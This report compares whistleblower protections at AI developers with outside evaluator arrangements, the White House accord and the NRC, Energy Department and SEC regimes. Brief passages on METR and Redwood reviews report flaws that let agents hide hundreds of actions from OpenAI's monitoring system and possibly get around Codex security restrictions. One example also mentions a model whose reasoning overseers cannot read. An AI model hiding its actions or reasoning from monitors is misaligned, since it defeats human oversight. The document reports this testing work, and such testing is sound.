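By January 2026 OpenAI was the only major AI company that had published its full whistleblowing policy, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. Anthropic had described its policy and promised to publish it. Google and Meta have public codes of conduct that cover every kind of misconduct, and xAI mentioned whistleblowing briefly in its 2025 safety framework. OpenAI's policy attracts the most detailed criticism partly because critics can read all of it.

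The companies' policies are most alike on anonymous reporting. OpenAI has run a 24-hour anonymous hotline since April 2024, and Google has a helpline that accepts anonymous reports. In the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of that policy. California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel.

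Who investigates matters more. AIWI found it unclear whether the people who handle reports at OpenAI are separate from the legal department, human resources and the executives. An engineer who accuses an executive would want to know that the executive's subordinates won't run the inquiry. AIWI also objected that OpenAI doesn't promise that attorney-client privilege won't shield its investigations. If a company lawyer directs an inquiry, the company can argue that the findings are confidential legal advice. An employee who later sues for retaliation might then be unable to get the document showing that her report was right.

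Anthropic's 2024 policy sent reports to its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of keeping the company to its safety commitments. If a report concerned that officer, it could go to a member of the board. This dealt with one conflict of interest, but a report about any other senior executive would still have gone first to one of that executive's colleagues. Federal law requires Alphabet and Meta, as listed companies, to let staff send anonymous complaints about accounting to a committee of directors, but it doesn't require this for complaints about a dangerous model.

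Company policies matter more to contractors than to employees because SB 53 doesn't cover contractors. Google's code bans retaliation against "any worker here at Google" who reports a possible violation. That wording is broad enough to include the temporary staff and contractors whom Google also expects to follow the code. xAI's framework was much narrower, referring to protections for employees who tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. An engineer who thought a test was too short would find it hard to show an imminent threat.

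OpenAI, Google and Meta all have written policies that forbid retaliation, but AIWI warns that OpenAI's ban may be voluntary rather than legally binding. American employers commonly state that their policies are not contracts, so a worker who suffers retaliation may be unable to sue for breach of the policy and may need a statute that covers her report. Even then, if the company skipped a step that its policy required before firing her, she can use that as evidence that its stated reason was a pretext.

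### What the published scores measure

The Future of Life Institute scores companies on their contract terms using only their public statements. Anthropic did best, while Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba got zero. A company can earn full marks with one clear sentence, and the score doesn't measure how its managers react when somebody relies on that sentence.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the documents in which 12 companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks, a broader subject than retaliation. It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could improve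 a lot without inventing new practices.

The governance scores are the most relevant to whistleblowers. An employee who distrusts her managers could go to an executive responsible for risk or to internal auditors, if either had a real role. The median score for having a dedicated risk executive was zero, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues graded what companies had written down, so a company would score badly if it never mentioned its good auditors and could score well even if it ignored its own promises.

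Many companies' safety frameworks use vague wording, such as that the company "may consider" a step or will act "as appropriate". SB 53 protects an employee who reports that her company broke its framework, but this wording makes a breach hard to show. Companies also have a reason to stay vague, because specific promises expose them to fines of up to $1 million per violation.

### METR at Anthropic

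An outside evaluator working inside a company can learn of a problem without waiting for an employee to report it. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". It said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it would let evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

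The METR team at Anthropic has six people, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report published by NDTV. They have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors, but they may not see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question without revealing what was removed.

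These terms improved during the negotiations. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared exposing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic then became more open. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

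Anthropic has some reason to be careful, because METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public AI models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. METR's earlier work also gives reason to expect useful results. In March 2026, it reported that one of its staff had found several new weaknesses in Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents after attacking it for three weeks.

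UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. If Anthropic later disciplined an employee for telling METR about a skipped test, she could point to this unusually broad permission.

The ban on discussing architecture is the main weakness. The researcher in the earlier example, who learns that her company's next model will reason in strings of numbers, is concerned about an architecture. She could perhaps tell METR that overseers will no longer be able to read the model's reasoning, but METR would first ask why, and her answer might break the rule. The fired OpenAI researchers were worried about this kind of design, so even Anthropic's more generous terms might not have let them discuss it safely.

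### OpenAI's narrower terms

OpenAI's arrangement with METR in 2026 began more cautiously. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each placed one researcher inside the company to test its system for monitoring agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that both researchers were accompanied by staff on site and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. They could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff.

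The review worked as a technical test, since the two researchers found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring system and a possible way for OpenAI's Codex agents to get around security restrictions. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws in its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked this.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary on 22 October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and METR and Redwood could not disclose the redactions on their own, although they had been able to in some earlier evaluations. An employee who told them something important therefore couldn't count on the public learning that it had been left out.

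In November OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by Transluce, says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides whether to grant requests for more access, and may ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In return, Transluce may report which requests OpenAI refused, will give an uncensored version of its findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee, and can take disputes directly to that committee. An employee's warning could reach the directors through Transluce without passing through her managers, although the listed terms don't mention employees who talk to Transluce.

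thezvi argues that none of the four assessments, as publicly described, checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. That would leave out the most ordinary kind of whistleblower complaint. If an engineer knew that her team had skipped a promised test, none of the four evaluators would be responsible for investigating it. thezvi also points out that the evaluators have no access to Slack and can talk only to certain staff. However, these were the first agreements of a pilot, and OpenAI and Transluce plan a broader assessment in early 2027.

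Like OpenAI, other AI developers commonly limit evaluators. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that outside evaluators often receive limited access, information and time, which can make their results less reliable. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should give "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't define the word.

### Whether anything protects the employee who talks

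The published terms at both companies specify what evaluators may see and publish, but give much less detail about what will happen to an employee who tells an evaluator something her manager would rather keep private. An instruction to share information offers some protection, but Tomek Korbak says he was fired over dealings with METR that were part of his job. OpenAI says the three researchers broke its policies on sensitive information. Whichever account is right, other employees in that position would want written limits on what they may share.

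UA.News reports that Anthropic compared its arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors at the largest banks. The two arrangements give similar access, but bank employees have more protection from retaliation. Federal law forbids insured banks from punishing employees for telling a banking regulator about a possible violation of law, gross mismanagement or a substantial and specific danger to the public. The inspectors work for the government, so the bank can't choose or dismiss them. An AI developer picks its own evaluator, and American whistleblower laws mostly don't cover what employees tell that evaluator.

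A company could provide much of the missing protection by contract. It could publish a short list of subjects that staff may not discuss, name someone who can answer questions about borderline cases, and promise not to discipline anyone for an honest mistake. According to NDTV, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff. Private interviews would make it harder for managers to learn who said what. A promise in the evaluator's contract would be stronger if the contract also let the evaluator report publicly that the company had punished someone for cooperating.

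### The auditor commitment in the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. One of its four commitments is to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", which means nobody can sue a company for breaking them.

The accord may have had some effect. OpenAI presented its November agreements as a way of keeping its commitments under the accord, and thezvi accepts that they plausibly meet those commitments. But Sam Altman had promised on 12 September, before the accord, to give evaluators employee-level access, and Anthropic had made its own promise that month. OpenAI's agreements fall short of Altman's pledge, so the accord may have given the company an easier standard to meet.

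Koch and his co-authors, who help AI whistleblowers, object that under a voluntary system a company shares what it wants and hides the rest. They note that OpenAI disclosed the July attack only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. This is a fair criticism of relying on voluntary disclosure alone, but it is less persuasive against evaluators with the right to publish, since METR's reports have embarrassed companies that agreed to them. The accord's weakness for whistleblowers is that its reported terms give an employee no right to speak to the auditor and no remedy if the company punishes her for doing so.

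### Legal and technical advice for insiders

A worried employee often can't tell on her own whether the law would protect her if she reported a danger, or whether the danger is as serious as she thinks.

A lawyer can advise an employee in confidence before she reports a concern. Early advice is more useful because she can still choose a recipient the law lists and meet deadlines, which can be as short as 90 days. She should ask from her own phone or computer, not the company's. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, approached Daniel Kokotajlo after Vox reported on OpenAI's exit terms and then represented the Right to Warn group for free, according to AIWI. AIWI directs AI workers to free legal advice and tells them they needn't be in a crisis to ask for it.

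The second question is harder to ask safely, because an independent AI expert is neither a lawyer nor an official. AIWI has offered a service called Third Opinion, which puts an insider's anonymous question to outside experts and asks her to leave out confidential details. This works for a general question, such as whether a certain kind of monitoring failure is dangerous, but works badly if the answer depends on the design of a secret model. Her lawyer can sometimes hire the expert, and American courts may then treat the expert's conversations as part of the legal advice, but few employees would think of this before seeing a lawyer.

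Psst, a non-profit that Koch's co-author Amber Scorah helped found, lets workers deposit information in an encrypted digital safe, where Psst's lawyers can look for other people with similar concerns. If several engineers have separately described the same hidden failure, they can come forward together, with less risk to each than if they came forward alone. But depositing company documents could itself break a confidentiality agreement, even if nobody ever opens them.

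There is little public evidence on how well these services work. They keep their clients' names secret, so outsiders hear mostly about people who went public and would miss a success such as a client who took legal advice, reported a problem quietly and kept her job.

### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

Unlike AI evaluators, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors, has legal power over the companies it inspects. It keeps resident inspectors at every operating plant, and workers can speak to them without asking a manager.

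The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) employee-protection rule, section 50.7 of its regulations, forbids plant operators and their contractors from punishing a worker for raising a safety concern with the employer or the NRC. A company that breaks the rule can face a fine or, in principle, lose its licence. The rule also bans agreements that would discourage workers from giving the NRC information, so a plant operator couldn't use a clause like the ones in OpenAI's old exit papers to stop a worker from talking to the NRC. The NRC can't restore a worker's job or lost pay. To seek those, she has to file a separate complaint with the Labor Department within 180 days, as Walter Tamosaitis did.

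The NRC can also act without proof of retaliation. If complaints and interviews suggest that staff are afraid to speak, it can send the operator what it calls a chilling-effect letter, in which it describes the evidence and asks the company to explain how it will restore trust. The NRC publishes the letter, so investors, local residents and workers can read it.

In November 2015, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, was restarting a reactor at its Watts Bar plant in Tennessee when the water level in part of the cooling system rose unexpectedly. Workers complained to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) about pressure on the control-room operators. Inspectors interviewed staff, and on 23 March 2016 the NRC wrote to TVA that the operations department had a chilled work environment. Operators didn't feel free to raise concerns by every available route without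 fear of retaliation, and they thought people outside the control room had too much influence over their decisions.

TVA had to respond with a plan. In July 2017 it accepted a binding order with further commitments, after the NRC found that it had not fully complied with a 2009 order about protecting employees who raised concerns. In November 2020 the NRC proposed a fine of $903,471 for violations connected with the 2015 restart, including giving inspectors inaccurate information.

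The best argument for such letters is their speed. The letter arrived about four months after the restart, while the proposed fine took five years. If the regulator had waited until it could prove who was responsible, frightened operators would have been running a reactor in the meantime. But TVA had been under an order since 2009 and still needed another in 2017, so regulatory pressure didn't change the company's culture for good the first time.

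The NRC's system also leaves some retaliation claims uninvestigated by design. The agency offers mediation to workers who say they suffered retaliation, and it normally doesn't investigate a claim if the worker and her employer settle early. Settling may get her money sooner and spare her years of uncertainty. But her colleagues, whom a chilling-effect letter is supposed to reassure, may never find out whether the company retaliated against her.

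No American regulator has comparable powers over AI developers. An agency could write a similar letter without a licensing system, but it would need the right to interview staff privately and some way to compel the developer to answer.

### Energy Department contractors

A rule against retaliation can do little if the government seldom enforces it, as the Energy Department's nuclear sites show. The department, rather than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, oversees most safety matters at sites such as Hanford. Its rules forbid contractors to retaliate against workers who raise nuclear safety concerns, and it can penalise contractors that break this rule.

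In July 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that the Department of Energy had issued only two violation notices for retaliation in 20 years. In 2013 the department had decided that it lacked the authority to enforce a key part of its policy against retaliation over nuclear safety, although it had enforced that part before. GAO also found that the department had taken little or no action against contractors for creating a chilled work environment, partly because it had never clearly defined what counted as evidence of one.

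The Tamosaitis case and others from Hanford make it hard to believe that contractors rarely retaliated, even though the Energy Department issued only two notices in 20 years. The department probably issued so few because it depends on a handful of large contractors to do difficult work on schedule, and punishing one of them can delay a project that the department also has to defend to Congress. The NRC has less of this problem because it isn't a customer of the plants it regulates. The Pentagon could easily end up in the Energy Department's position if it came to rely on a few AI companies.

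GAO also criticised the department for relying on contractors' own assessments of whether their workers felt free to speak. Sandra Black, who ran the employee concerns programme at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, said that the contractor, Savannah River Nuclear Solutions, fired her in January 2015 after she spoke to GAO's investigators for this review. The company denied retaliating against her. Her allegation illustrates a general risk of speak-up policies, because the person who runs the channel works for the same employer as the people who use it and may also need protection.

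### Awards from the Securities and Exchange Commission

Unlike most other safeguards, the SEC can pay a whistleblower enough that she no longer needs her career. Under the award programme that Congress created in 2010, someone who voluntarily gives the SEC original information can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected if the case leads to penalties of more than $1 million. She can stay anonymous if a lawyer files the report for her.

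By September 2024 the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers. That is about $5 million each, but a few very large awards raise the average. The largest, in May 2023, was nearly $279 million. In the year to September 2024, the SEC awarded about $255 million to 47 people and received 24,980 tips, more than 14,000 of them from two people. Even without those, tips far outnumbered awards, though the two numbers aren't directly comparable because a case can take years to lead to an award.

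These figures show that people use the programme and that some of their information leads to large penalties, but not how many reports the money prompted, since some people would have come forward anyway. For an AI researcher with $2 million in equity, an average award would more than cover the loss of that equity, but she would have a high chance of getting nothing.

The SEC can also punish retaliation itself. Its first such case, in 2014, involved the head trader at Paradigm Capital Management, an investment adviser. He told the firm that he had reported improper trades to the SEC. The SEC found that the firm then removed him from his post, made him a compliance assistant and took away his supervisory duties. Paradigm paid $2.2 million to settle the retaliation charge and the charges over the trades, without admitting or denying the findings. The trader later received a whistleblower award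 of more than $600,000, the maximum share. The SEC treated a change of duties as serious retaliation even without a dismissal, which is encouraging for a researcher who loses her team but keeps her salary.

The SEC's whistleblower award programme covers only violations of securities law, so a warning about a dangerous model would qualify only if the company had also misled investors. An employee who tells only her manager gets no award, just as Paul Somers, who reported only internally, got no protection under Dodd-Frank. The programme rewards people for going outside the company, which may undermine the internal channels that AI developers are now building.

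### The safeguards compared

| Safeguard | Pressure it addresses | Evidence that it works | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company speak-up policy | Punishment by a direct manager; fear of using one's name | Companies with busier hotlines faced fewer lawsuits and smaller fines, though this may reflect better management | The company investigates itself, and a broken promise may give the worker no claim |
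| Third-party evaluator inside the company | Managers who ignore or suppress a warning | METR found new flaws in the monitoring systems of both Anthropic and OpenAI | Staff who talk have little legal protection, and companies limit the subjects |
| White House accord | Pressure on evaluators and staff to accept secrecy | Evaluators began work at two signatories within months, but both had already promised this | Nobody can enforce it, and its reported terms don't protect employees |
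| Legal and technical advice | Isolation; restrictive contracts; missed deadlines | The Right to Warn group went public with a free lawyer | Technical advisers usually can't hear secrets safely, and results stay private |
| NRC rule and chilling-effect letters | Dismissal, transfer and fear spreading among colleagues | The Watts Bar letter came within about four months and led to further commitments | TVA needed repeated orders, and early settlements usually end the NRC's inquiry |
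| Energy Department contractor rules | Retaliation by government contractors | Little; GAO found two violation notices in 20 years | The department seldom enforced its rules against companies it relied on |
| SEC awards and retaliation cases | Lost income, demotion and contracts that block reports | More than $2.2 billion awarded to 444 people by September 2024; Paradigm's settlement | They cover securities violations, and most tips earn nothing |
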